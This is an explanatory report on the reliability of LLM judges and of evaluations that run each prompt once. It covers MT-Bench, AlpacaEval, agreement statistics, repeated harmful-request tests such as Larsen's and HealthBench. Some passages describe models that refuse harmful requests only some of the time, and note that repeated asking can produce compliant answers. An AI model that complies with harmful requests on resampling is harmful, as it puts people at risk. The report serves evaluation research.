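# The reliability of LLM judges and of evaluations that run each prompt once

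## What an LLM judge does and what it means for one to be reliable

An LLM judge, also called a "grader" or "autorater", is a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. Researchers and developers use one to assess things that no simple program can check, such as whether an essay reads well, whether medical advice leaves out a danger, or whether a chatbot should have refused. Human raters can also do this, but they are slow and expensive. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) put the cost of running one model through their 500-prompt benchmark with an LLM judge at 20 dollars.

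In many of these evaluations, the evaluator sends each prompt on a fixed list to the model under test once, gets one verdict from the judge on each answer, and reports the average. That average depends on the model, but also on which answers the model happened to produce, which verdicts the judge happened to return, which judge the evaluator picked, and which prompts were on the list. The evaluator cannot separate these effects from a single run.

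### From a prompt to a score

One example is MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The first part of one question is to write a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii. The evaluator sends this to the model under test, which writes the post word by word, choosing each word with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at zero the model always chooses the most likely word. The evaluator then sends the second part, which is to rewrite the post so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

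Next, the evaluator assembles a prompt containing the judge's instructions, the question and the answer. Zheng and colleagues instruct the judge to act impartially, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to write a short explanation, and to finish with a rating from 1 to 10, which is the verdict. The judge puts the rating in double square brackets so that a small program can find it.

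The aggregate score is the average of 160 verdicts, one for each of the two turns in 80 questions. In 2023 GPT-4, which was also the judge, scored 8.99, GPT-3.5 scored 7.94 and the small open model LLaMA-13B scored 2.61. Each verdict is a single rating of a single answer. The judge might have given a different rating to a second Hawaii post from the same model, or to the same post on a second reading.

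The alternative to scoring one answer is to show the judge two answers to the same prompt and have it pick the better one or declare a tie. Comparing every model with every other gets expensive fast: 20 models make 190 pairs, on every prompt. So benchmarks of this type usually set each model against one fixed baseline model and report a win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, define it as

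$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[f(z_m, z_b, x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the answers of the tested model and the baseline, and $f$ is the judge's probability that the tested model's answer is better. The expectation is the average over prompts. A model compared with itself scores 50.

Zheng and colleagues expected single scores to miss small differences between answers, and to change more than pairwise comparisons do when someone changes the judge model. In their data, when GPT-4 picked a winner under both formats, it picked the same one in 95% to 97% of cases. With ties counted, agreement fell to 70%, so most disagreements were cases where one format produced a tie and the other a winner.

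### Where the method came from

Later work on LLM judges builds on the paper by Zheng and colleagues, though others were working on the same idea (the paper cites an earlier blog post of their own and about ten other papers). They recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to vote on pairs of answers from six models, and compared about 3,000 votes with GPT-4's verdicts. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

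This result did a lot to make LLM judges respectable, but it is narrower than the headline figures suggest. When ties and verdicts that changed after the two answers swapped places are included, all of these figures are between 63% and 67%. Agreement was close to 100% when the two models were very unequal but about 70% when they were well matched, which is when an evaluator most needs a judge. Zheng and colleagues also studied only helpfulness. They wrote that the paper largely neglects safety, and expected that new judge instructions would extend the method to it.

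Four benchmarks come up again and again in the literature on judges:

- MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and coding. The judge rates each turn from 1 to 10.
- AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a GPT-4 Turbo baseline, in random order, and the score is a win rate.
- Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts, which Li and colleagues filtered automatically out of 200,000 real user queries. The judge compares each answer with a baseline's on a five-point scale, once in each order, which makes 1,000 verdicts per model.
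- Chatbot Arena, which its operators now call Arena, has no LLM judge. Visitors to a website type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote.

Chatbot Arena has become the standard comparison for automatic benchmarks because its rankings come from real people's votes. Dubois and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 across 38 models between the Chatbot Arena ranking and their corrected version of AlpacaEval, which averages results over 805 prompts. Even with a correlation that high, the LLM judge could still be wrong on many individual prompts, provided its mistakes don't systematically favor some models over others.

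### What a judge configuration fixes

A judge configuration consists of the model version, instructions, output format, answer order and sampling settings that determine how the judge works. Two evaluators can both report an MT-Bench score from an LLM judge but have used quite different configurations.

The most obvious part of a judge's set-up is the model version. Zheng and colleagues took their sample verdicts from one dated version of GPT-4 and warned that future versions might not reproduce them. It is easier to overlook what the judge is shown. In MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues showed the judge the whole two-turn conversation, because GPT-4 had trouble locating the earlier answer when the turns came in separate prompts. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, re-ran judges on MT-Bench but gave them each turn alone, so a judge had to rate a rewritten blog post, for example,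 without having seen the original. The order of answers also differs. AlpacaEval randomises it, Arena-Hard uses both orders, and Ayyagari's main experiment always put the baseline's answer first.

Even the output format can matter. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of the verdicts from the judge gemini-2.5-pro were unreadable because the explanation came first and hit the length limit before the judge reached its verdict. Ayyagari had also set the judge's reasoning budget to the minimum, which probably made this worse. Switching to a format with a separate field for the verdict almost eliminated the problem. Dropping unreadable verdicts and averaging the rest unintentionally changes the set of prompts that the average covers.

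### A judge can be repeatable and wrong

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity is how well it measures what it is meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI evaluation, illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but not valid.

An LLM judge can be perfectly reliable without measuring which answer is better. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer, and an evaluator uses it to compare two models on 100 prompts, always showing model X first. X wins all 100 comparisons, and wins them all again when the evaluator repeats the judging. If the evaluator then puts X second, X loses every comparison. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) use the same hypothetical judge in *Reliability without Validity*, and both they and Zheng and colleagues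 measured milder forms of this position bias in real judges.

Shuffling the order at random removes Model X's unfair advantage, but a judge that always picks the first answer will then give every model a win rate of about 50%, regardless of the quality of its answers. Judging each pair in both orders is more informative because it shows that the judge's verdicts contradict each other. Zheng and colleagues used a cautious rule under which an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders and anything else is a tie, so a judge that always picks the first answer would produce only ties.

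Swapping the order of the answers catches position bias but not other systematic errors. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten math questions, in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 trials it accepted an incorrect answer as correct. In at least one of these cases, GPT-4 could solve the problem when given the question alone, but the answers it was judging misled it. When the judge first worked out its own solution and then received it as a reference, failures fell to 3 in 20. The sample is small, but the drop is large, and it did not come from repeating the judgments.

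It is hard to tell how far a judge is wrong to favor longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues told the AlpacaEval baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own standard answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, its win rate fell to 22.9%. The longer answers may have deserved some of that gain, since human raters also tend to like length. Dubois and colleagues then fitted a regression to estimate what the judge would have preferred had both answers been equally long, and the win rates ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the uncorrected judge favored length more than people do, but the improvement is not conclusive (p = 0.07).

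Reliability still matters, because a verdict that changes at every reading can be right about a single answer only by luck. An average over many such verdicts is another matter. A classical result, the Spearman–Brown formula, describes how reliability grows with the length of a test:

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the reliability of one item, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models, and $K$ is the number of items. In a simulation by Stanford AIMS Lab, one graded response has a reliability of only about 0.09. With a hundred such items, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.91. The same judge can therefore be much too unreliable for a verdict on a single prompt but adequate for an aggregate score, so the two need separate treatment.

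The formula relies on errors being independent across prompts. A judge that prefers long answers does so on every prompt, so averaging over prompts does not reduce that error.

### Four sources of variation

A score from an LLM judge can change for four reasons. They call for different experiments, and a one-run evaluation treats them differently.

| Source of variation | What a one-run evaluation does with it | How to expose it |
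|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Draws one answer per prompt | Re-sampling: send the same prompt again |
| The judge's verdicts | Draws one verdict per answer | Re-judging: have the judge assess the unchanged answer again |
| The judge configuration | Holds it fixed | Change the judge or its instructions and keep the answers |
| The prompt set | Holds it fixed | Use other prompts of the same kind |

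Answers vary because models choose words partly at random. The judge is also a model, so its verdicts vary too, and Ayyagari found that this can happen even with the judge's temperature at zero. The configuration and the prompt list stay fixed within a one-run evaluation, but someone else could reasonably have chosen different ones.

If an evaluator runs the whole evaluation ten times and gets nearly the same score each time, random variation in the answers and verdicts largely averages out in the score. The ten runs don't show how the score would change with a different judge or a different list of prompts. They also don't separate variation in the answers from variation in the verdicts, because each run generated new answers and new verdicts. To isolate the judge's variation, the evaluator has to keep the answers fixed and judge them again. Ayyagari did this, and noted that real benchmark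 runs have additional variation because they generate new answers every time.

Lists of this kind differ from author to author. Stanford AIMS Lab lists disagreement among judges separately from the wording and format of the test prompts. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, looks only at the judging stage and splits it into four layers: random instability within one judge, systematic bias, sensitivity to instructions and temperature, and disagreement between judge models. Any such list is more useful if it separates variation in one judge's repeated verdicts from variation between judge configurations, because repeating one judge a thousand times shows how stable it is but not whether another judge would agree.

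Evaluators often attach error bars to a single run. Li and colleagues get theirs by bootstrapping, which means they draw at random, with replacement, from their existing verdicts and recompute the win rates, repeating this 100 times. The spread of the results gives a fair idea of how the score would change with another sample of similar prompts. It also includes some luck in answers and verdicts, since each prompt's result contains one draw of both, but that luck can't be separated from real differences between prompts. If a model fails one prompt out of 500, it may fail that prompt every time or one time in five, and the single result looks the same either way. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the general point that with one trial per prompt, a model's particular weakness on that prompt can't be statistically distinguished from a bad draw.

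A formula from the same chapter shows what more prompts can and cannot buy. With $n$ prompts and $j$ judges, the error in comparing models (as a variance) comes to

$$E = \frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{judge}}}{j} + \frac{V_{\text{rest}}}{n j}$$

Here $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is how much the models' relative standing shifts from prompt to prompt, and $V_{\text{judge}}$ is how much it shifts from judge to judge. The last numerator, $V_{\text{rest}}$, covers all other variation, including chance differences between runs. With a single judge ($j = 1$), going from 500 prompts to 5,000 divides the prompt term and the last term by ten but leaves the judge term unchanged. If judges disagree a lot about which models are better, a bigger benchmark with one judge just measures that judge's opinion more precisely.

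### Measures of agreement

The plainest way to compare two sets of verdicts is the share of items on which they match. That share can look impressive when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater gave verdicts at random, in that rater's usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means the raters agree less often than they would by chance.

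Suppose two raters each grade 200 answers as pass or fail, each says "pass" 90% of the time, and they agree on 85% of the answers. By chance alone, both would say "pass" on 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both would say "fail" on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. It is this low because each rater failed 20 answers, but only 5 of these were the same. In a safety test, where the failures matter most, either rater would be a poor substitute for the other.

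Kappa can measure agreement between two judges, between a judge and a human, or between one judge's ratings on two occasions. Unweighted kappa suits labels such as pass and fail. On a 1-to-10 scale, it treats a 7 and an 8 as disagreeing as much as a 1 and a 10, so weighted versions count larger gaps as greater disagreement.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.6 means the rankings disagree on 20% of pairs.

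The flip rate is the most confusing measure because people use the term for three different quantities. Suppose a judge assesses one item ten times and chooses answer A seven times and answer B three times.

- The minority share is the share of verdicts outside the majority, here 3 of 10, or 30%. Yagubyan uses "flip rate" in this sense.
- The share of disagreeing pairs is the chance that two runs picked at random give different verdicts. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and 7 × 3 = 21 of them disagree, which is 47%. This is Ayyagari's "flip rate", and a change from a win to a tie counts as a disagreement.
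- The share of items that ever changed counts an item as flipped if even one verdict differed from the rest. This item counts in full. Ayyagari has a separate name for this quantity, "waver fraction".

These measures can differ widely across a whole benchmark. Suppose a judge assesses 100 items ten times each, giving the same verdict every time on 90 items and splitting 7 to 3 on the other 10. The average minority share is 3%, the average share of disagreeing pairs is 4.7%, and the share of items whose verdict ever changed is 10%. All three figures accurately describe the same 1,000 verdicts, so a critic and a defender of LLM judges could each truthfully cite the one that favors their view.

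The share of items whose verdict ever changed grows with the number of runs. If a judge has a 5% chance of returning its less common verdict on an item, two runs will disagree about 10% of the time, but ten runs will contain at least one disagreement about 40% of the time. This measure should therefore be used to compare two judges only when both had the same number of runs.

Norman and colleagues also report a "position flip rate", the share of items on which the verdict changes when the two answers swap positions. It measures position bias and so concerns validity, although its name suggests that it is related to the other three measures. From here on, this report states which quantity each flip rate refers to.

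## One answer per prompt: harmful requests asked twenty times

A model that refuses a harmful request in a one-run safety test may refuse it every time or only some of the time. Larsen (2026) tested this in *The Instability of Safety* by giving each of 876 harmful requests to the same models twenty times.

The requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections that safety researchers often use. The requests are worded plainly, without the tricks people use to stop models from refusing. Larsen sent them to four open models: Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B from Alibaba, and Gemma 3 12B from Google. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, and all four are small by current standards. Each model answered at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), with five random seeds (the numbers that start off the random choices) at each. That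 makes 20 answers per prompt from each model and 70,080 in total.

An LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled every answer "refuse", "partial" (some help, with hedging or warnings) or "comply". Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the answers from two of the models, and some of the results below come from that judge.

### How many prompts changed label

Larsen's "flip rate" is the share of prompts whose label changed at least once. Over all 20 answers, it ranges from 18% to 28%, depending on the model.

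| Model | Temp. 0 (5 answers) | Temp. 0.3 (5 answers) | Temp. 0.7 (5 answers) | Temp. 1.0 (5 answers) | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The last column is higher than the others partly because this kind of flip rate grows with the number of answers. If a prompt counts as unstable only when at least five of its 20 labels differ from the most common one, the share of unstable prompts is between 6.7% (Gemma) and 12.0% (Qwen 2.5).

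Raising the temperature made the labels less predictable without making the models more compliant. Compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0 (3.0%), though Larsen suspects some of those answers were too incoherent to help anyone.

Many of the changes involve the "partial" label. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of prompts changed label. The figure drops to 17.8% if partial answers count as complying, and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. So for fewer than half of the prompts that changed label, the model complied fully in some answers and gave partial answers or refusals in others.

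The instability is also concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword, and 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable by the stricter rule, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that the models are unsure whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful at all, which seems plausible. The exact percentages need some caution, because the figures for copyright, hacking and misinformation imply about 132 unstable prompts, while the highest total Larsen reports for any model is about 125 (perhaps some prompts matched two categories). Still, the copyright requests seem to account for most of the serious instability, though they make up only an eighth of the prompts and are not the requests people worry about most.

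### One answer against the majority

For Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, Larsen calculated how often a single answer's label matched the majority label for that prompt. When the majority was taken over all 20 answers, pooled across four temperatures, the labels matched 92.5% of the time. When it was taken over only the five answers at one temperature, they matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. Using the majority of three answers instead of one raised the pooled figure to 95.1%, and using ten raised it to 97.8%. Larsen therefore recommends at least three answers per prompt for benchmarks, and at least ten when a deployment decision depends on the result.

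If 14 of a prompt's 20 labels are "refuse", an answer picked at random matches the majority 70% of the time. Agreement averaged over all prompts is therefore the average share of labels in the majority. Larsen reports this average for all four models under the Claude judge, so the agreement rate is also known for the other three. A single answer matches the majority 96.7% to 98.6% of the time at temperature 0 and 92.6% to 96.4% at temperature 1.0.

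The fixed-temperature figures also overstate how reliable a single answer is, because each answer is compared with a majority that it helped determine. Suppose a model refuses a prompt exactly half the time and complies the other half. Out of five answers, at least three must match, and the majority averages 69% of the answers. Larsen's method would therefore give 69% agreement even though each answer is random.

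A more basic problem with treating the most common label as the truth is that it hides less frequent harmful answers. One request for a copyrighted passage drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones. Because "refuse" is the most common label, a test that runs the prompt once and gets a refusal counts as correct, although the model gave at least part of the text in half its answers. A model that complies with a dangerous request 30% of the time has a serious safety problem, even if it usually refuses.

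Someone who wants a harmful answer can keep asking. Larsen found that at least one of the 20 answers complied in 454 of 3,504 combinations of prompt and model. Among those 454, the median expected number of attempts needed to get a compliant answer was two. That median excludes combinations in which no answer complied, and some of the compliant labels may be the judge's mistakes. Even so, a table of majority labels would leave out many of the 454.

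### Two models that both fail 5 prompts in 100

A one-run evaluation understates the uncertainty in some things a reader might want to learn from its score, but not in the average itself. People often take results like these to mean that it understates the uncertainty in the average too.

Suppose two models take a safety test with 100 prompts. Model X always fails the same 5 prompts and passes the other 95. Model Y has a 5% chance of failing any prompt each time it is asked. Both average five failures in a single run. After twenty runs, X will have failed only those 5 prompts, while Y will have failed about 64 at least once, because its chance of passing a given prompt all twenty times is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

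Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula that separates the two cases. It treats the prompts as a random sample from a much larger set of similar prompts. With $n$ prompts and $K$ answers to each, the variance of the average score $\bar{s}$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}} + \sigma^2_{\text{answer}}/K}{n}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$ is how much the true failure rate varies between prompts, and $\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}$ is how much the result varies between repeated answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Collecting more answers per prompt reduces only the answer variance's contribution to the error, while adding prompts reduces the contribution of both.

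In a pass-or-fail test, the variance between prompts and the variance between answers to the same prompt always add up to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the overall failure rate. With a 5% failure rate, the sum is 0.0475 for both models, but all of X's variance is between prompts and all of Y's is between answers.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt variance | 0.0475 | 0 |
| Answer variance | 0 | 0.0475 |
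| Standard error of the average after 1 run | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Standard error after 20 runs | 2.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Standard deviation of the score between re-runs on the same prompts | 0 | 2.2 points |
| Prompts failed at least once in 20 runs | 5 | about 64 |

An evaluator who runs each prompt once computes the standard error from the spread of scores across prompts, which already includes the random variation between answers to the same prompt. The result is 2.2 points for both models, which is correct. Evaluators who compute this error bar will therefore not be overconfident about the average after a single run.

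Repeating the test can make an evaluator more overconfident. Twenty runs of model X yield 2,000 answers with 100 failures. Treating these as 2,000 independent results gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, but the real uncertainty about X's failure rate on other prompts of the same kind is still 2.2 points. Miller recommends averaging the results for each prompt first, then computing the standard error across those averages.

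Larsen warns that evaluators using different seeds "could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model". This is true for individual prompts, but Larsen's figures suggest it is not true for the average over all 876 prompts. When partial answers count as complying, the less common of the two labels makes up 3.2% of a prompt's answers on average. The average variance of a prompt's answers is therefore at most 0.032, and the refusal rate should vary between runs on the same prompts with a standard deviation of at most 0.6 percentage points. The ordinary standard error for a model that refuses 80% of these prompts is about 1.4 points, so most of the uncertainty comes from which prompts are on the list.

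### What a single answer cannot show

The evaluator can't tell from one run whether a model is like X or Y, which matters to anyone who has to act on the result. X's developers can look at five prompts, find out what they have in common, and perhaps fix it. Y's developers would fix the five failures from one run and find about five different ones in the next.

One answer to a prompt gives almost no information about how often a model fails on it. Even if a model refuses a request 20 times out of 20, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%, since at that rate a clean run of 20 would still happen about one time in 20. A model that gives a dangerous answer to a prompt 1% of the time will probably not do so in twenty tries, but will do so about a thousand times if people send it that prompt 100,000 times. An evaluator who cares about such rare failures needs many answers per prompt and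 a score that doesn't average the failures away, such as the worst of several answers.

A single run also gives only an upper limit on how much the score would vary between re-runs. For a pass-or-fail test, the standard deviation between re-runs on the same prompts can range from zero, as with X, to the full standard error, as with Y. Two runs are enough for a rough estimate, because the prompts on which they disagree directly show how much the answers vary.

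Sampling more answers per prompt doesn't bias the average up or down, because a single answer is already an unbiased sample of the model's behavior. This makes one well-known kind of result suspicious, in which models look much less safe when more answers are sampled. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on 90 prompts from the AIR-BENCH safety benchmark. With three answers per prompt at temperature 0, two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B, had nearly equal safety scores of 0.989 and 0.978. With 100 answers per prompt at the same temperature, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing had hidden the difference.

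Most of the difference must have another cause. The safety score gave half a point to an answer that neither clearly refused nor gave harmful help, while the failure rate counted that answer as a complete failure. Gemma gave such answers 14% of the time. Scoring the 100-answer results by the half-point rule brings the two models to about 0.92 and 0.88, closer to the original scores but still well below them. The remaining gap is too large to be chance in 270 answers, so something else about the scoring probably differed between the two phases.

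In Broadwater's data, the gap between Gemma and GPT-OSS-20B depends heavily on what counts as a failure, and re-sampling would not settle which definition to use. If only harmful answers count, Gemma fails about four times as often as GPT-OSS-20B. Adding unclear refusals raises the ratio to eleven. Adding gibberish, which GPT-OSS-20B produced in 6% of its answers and Gemma almost never produced, lowers it to 2.5.

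### More answers or more prompts

Suppose an evaluator can afford 1,000 answers. Miller's formula implies that sending 1,000 prompts once each estimates an average at least as well as sending 100 prompts ten times each, and nearly always better. The answer noise is the same either way because it depends on the total number of answers, but the prompt noise is ten times smaller with 1,000 prompts. So if the evaluator needs only the average, one answer per prompt is the best use of the money, as long as good new prompts cost about as much as new answers.

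Evaluators often don't have more prompts to add, because someone has to write and check each one, while another answer costs a fraction of a cent to a few cents. With a fixed list of prompts, re-sampling answers is the only way left to reduce the noise. How much it helps depends on how much answers to the same prompt vary compared with how much average results vary between prompts. Miller works through a pass-or-fail test in which the success rate on each question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The answer variance is then twice the prompt variance. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but even an infinite number would cut it by only two thirds.

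The gain can matter when two models are close. In another of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, an evaluator who collects one answer per question can reliably detect only differences of 13.2 percentage points or more between two models. With ten answers per question, the threshold falls to 7.5 points. Both figures assume that the evaluator compares the models question by question, which removes the part of the prompt noise that the models share because the same questions are hard for both.

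In real data, adding prompts can have an even larger advantage over repeating them. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, measured how much more willing a model becomes to answer a request after it has refused a bigger version of it. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with 60 requests, increasing the answers per request from one to ten in each condition narrowed the margin of error from 12.9 to 8.6 points. With ten answers per request in each condition, increasing the number of requests from 10 to 60 narrowed it from 19.4 to 8.7. Most of the variation came from real differences between requests, which more answers could not remove.

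Some researchers now routinely repeat their runs. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports. They used 100 questions, generated every answer three times and applied Miller's question-by-question comparison. Their own system scored 0.06 higher in correctness than a simple baseline, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to +0.20. This was not a clear win, and repeating the runs kept them from claiming one based on a lucky run.

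### Why labels change at temperature zero

In Larsen's experiment, models often gave different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where a model always takes the most likely next word and so should give the same answer each time. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers for 73% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 for only 18%.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) explains how this happens. A server processes several requests together, and the mix of requests affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Each addition is rounded slightly, so a different order can give a slightly different total. If two words are almost tied for most likely, that difference is enough to change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may be different. In the paper's own re-runs at temperature 0, only 12% to 58% of the answers repeated exactly, depending on the run. The verdicts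 changed far less, with 1.0% to 4.3% flipping, and the flips nearly canceled out in the totals.

The judge can also label the same answer differently from one run to the next, because Larsen left the Claude judge at its default temperature of 1.0. Qwen 2.5 gave the same text five times for 154 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of them. So the judge alone accounts for at least 9 of the 81 prompts on which Qwen 2.5 appeared to change its behavior at temperature 0. The true number could be much higher. At the same rate, the judge would produce about 51 flips across all 876 prompts, but that is a rough guess, since prompts that draw identical answers may be unusually easy or hard to judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge gave mixed labels to only 1 of the 643 prompts with identical answers.

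The choice of judge also matters somewhat. The share of prompts whose label ever changed for Llama 3.1 8B was 32% with the Llama judge and 27% with Claude. For the two models that both judges had labeled, the share fell from 26.8% to 17.5% when Larsen kept only the answers on which the judges agreed. Much of the instability therefore remains when the labels are not in dispute. Larsen points out that the nine-point drop is not an estimate of judge noise, because judges disagree most about borderline answers, and a model that really wavers will produce many of those.

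In safety tests at temperature 0, one answer matched the majority 98.7% of the time, but Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. At temperature 0, a model always gives its most likely answer. If it gets a true-or-false question right 60% of the time at temperature 1.0, it always gets it right at temperature 0, and if it was right only 40% of the time, it is now always wrong. In one of Miller's examples, this leaves the average unchanged but triples the variance between prompts, which re-sampling cannot reduce. In another, the average rises from 67% to 75%.

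With refusals, the same effect would make a model that complies with a harmful request 40% of the time at its normal settings look perfectly safe at temperature 0. Long answers are messier than a single true or false, but the risk is similar. A test at temperature 0 is very repeatable, and it's the right test if people will use the model at that setting. Otherwise, it measures a somewhat different system from the one in use.

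### Do larger models waver too?

Larsen tested no models above 12 billion parameters and leaves open whether larger ones behave differently. Several studies from 2026 asked larger models the same thing more than once. None repeats Larsen's design, but together they suggest that the problem persists in larger models.

The largest test comes from the same work by Jordan, who sent 7,664 prompts once to each of six commercial models at their default settings. Jordan then took the prompts each model had refused, excluded the openly harmful ones, and sent the rest four more times. Two LLM judges labeled each response, and a label counted only if both agreed. Among prompts with at least three agreed labels, the share that drew both a refusal and an answer was 1.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol, 10.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 15.0% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the three smaller models in between.

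These numbers can't reliably rank the models, because the judges disagreed most about borderline answers, which are the ones most likely to make a prompt count as mixed. Under other reasonable ways of handling those disputes, the figure for GPT-5.6 sol ranges from 1.1% to 29.1%, and under the most permissive rule all six models are between 22% and 35%. Jordan treats the shares only as orders of magnitude. The shares also can't be compared with Larsen's, because Jordan re-sent only prompts that a model had already refused, most of them harmless, and four answers reveal fewer changes than twenty.

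A model may refuse a borderline prompt on one run and answer it on another. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes asking OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Chat twenty times to score a pseudoscientific claim about the "genetic integrity" of human groups. The model refused 6 times and gave a score the other 14. In a later round it refused 3 times out of 20, a drop that could easily be chance. It also gave both kinds of response at temperature 0. The paper's average scores for the model leave out the refusals, which makes the model look more willing to answer than it was. An evaluator who ran the prompt only once would not have known that the model gives both kinds of response.

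When a request is clearly dangerous, the strongest models look much more consistent. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 biology prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse, and sent each prompt five times to each of 19 models at temperature 0.7. Seven models refused all 75 times: four versions of Claude, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 72 times. Claude's results are weak evidence of the model's own consistency, because all of its refusals came from a filter that the provider runs outside the model.

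Weaker models varied more. A model that responded the same way to each prompt all five times would have a total number of refusals divisible by five. Qwen3 Next 80B refused 36 times and MiniMax M2.7 refused 54, so each must have refused at least one prompt on some runs but not others. GLM-5 refused 55 times, so it could have always refused 11 prompts and never refused the other 4, or it could have varied on all 15.

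Weidener and colleagues give a 95% interval of 95.1% to 100% for the refusal rate of the models with perfect records. This interval treats the 75 answers as independent, although they come from only 15 prompts, each run five times. If a model's response to a prompt never changes, five tries provide no more information than one, and the same method applied to 15 refusals out of 15 gives a lower limit of about 80%. The repeated tries are good evidence that these models reliably refuse these 15 prompts, but much weaker evidence of how they would respond to other dangerous prompts.

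## Average answers and worst answers: HealthBench and Humanity's First Exam

Evaluators who sample several answers to each prompt usually average the results. Averaging makes the score steadier but hides the occasional terrible answer. Two benchmarks also measure the bad answers. HealthBench, a test of health advice that OpenAI released in May 2025, includes a score based on the worst of several answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives models easy questions and awards full credit only for getting them right every time.

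### How a HealthBench score comes about

HealthBench is a fixed set of 5,000 health conversations, and the model being tested writes the next reply in each. *TheraAgent* (2026), a paper on AI treatment planning that reuses the conversations, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed. They wrote a separate list of criteria for each conversation. Each criterion is worth a set number of points, which is negative if the criterion describes a mistake.

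The judge, GPT-4.1, grades each criterion separately as met or not met. Its default temperature is 0.5, so its verdicts can vary too. A program then adds up the points for the criteria that the answer met and divides by the total of the positive points. Suppose a conversation's criteria award 10, 6 and 4 points for mentioning three useful things and subtract 8 for recommending a dangerous dose. An answer that mentions the first two things scores 16/20, or 0.80. If it also recommends the dangerous dose, it scores 8/20, or 0.40. The model's overall score is the average over conversations.

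Different judges agree fairly easily on small yes-or-no decisions like these. In *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which examines OpenAI's later HealthBench Professional, several models judged whether answers met the criteria, and their agreement was high (a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88). The same models barely agreed on which criteria were badly written (0.08 to 0.30), so judges can agree on whether an answer meets a criterion without agreeing that the criterion is good. By majority vote, five models found that 56% of the criteria were too rigid or didn't fit the conversation, and that 89% of the conversations lacked a criterion they needed. Those percentages are shaky because the models agreed so little.

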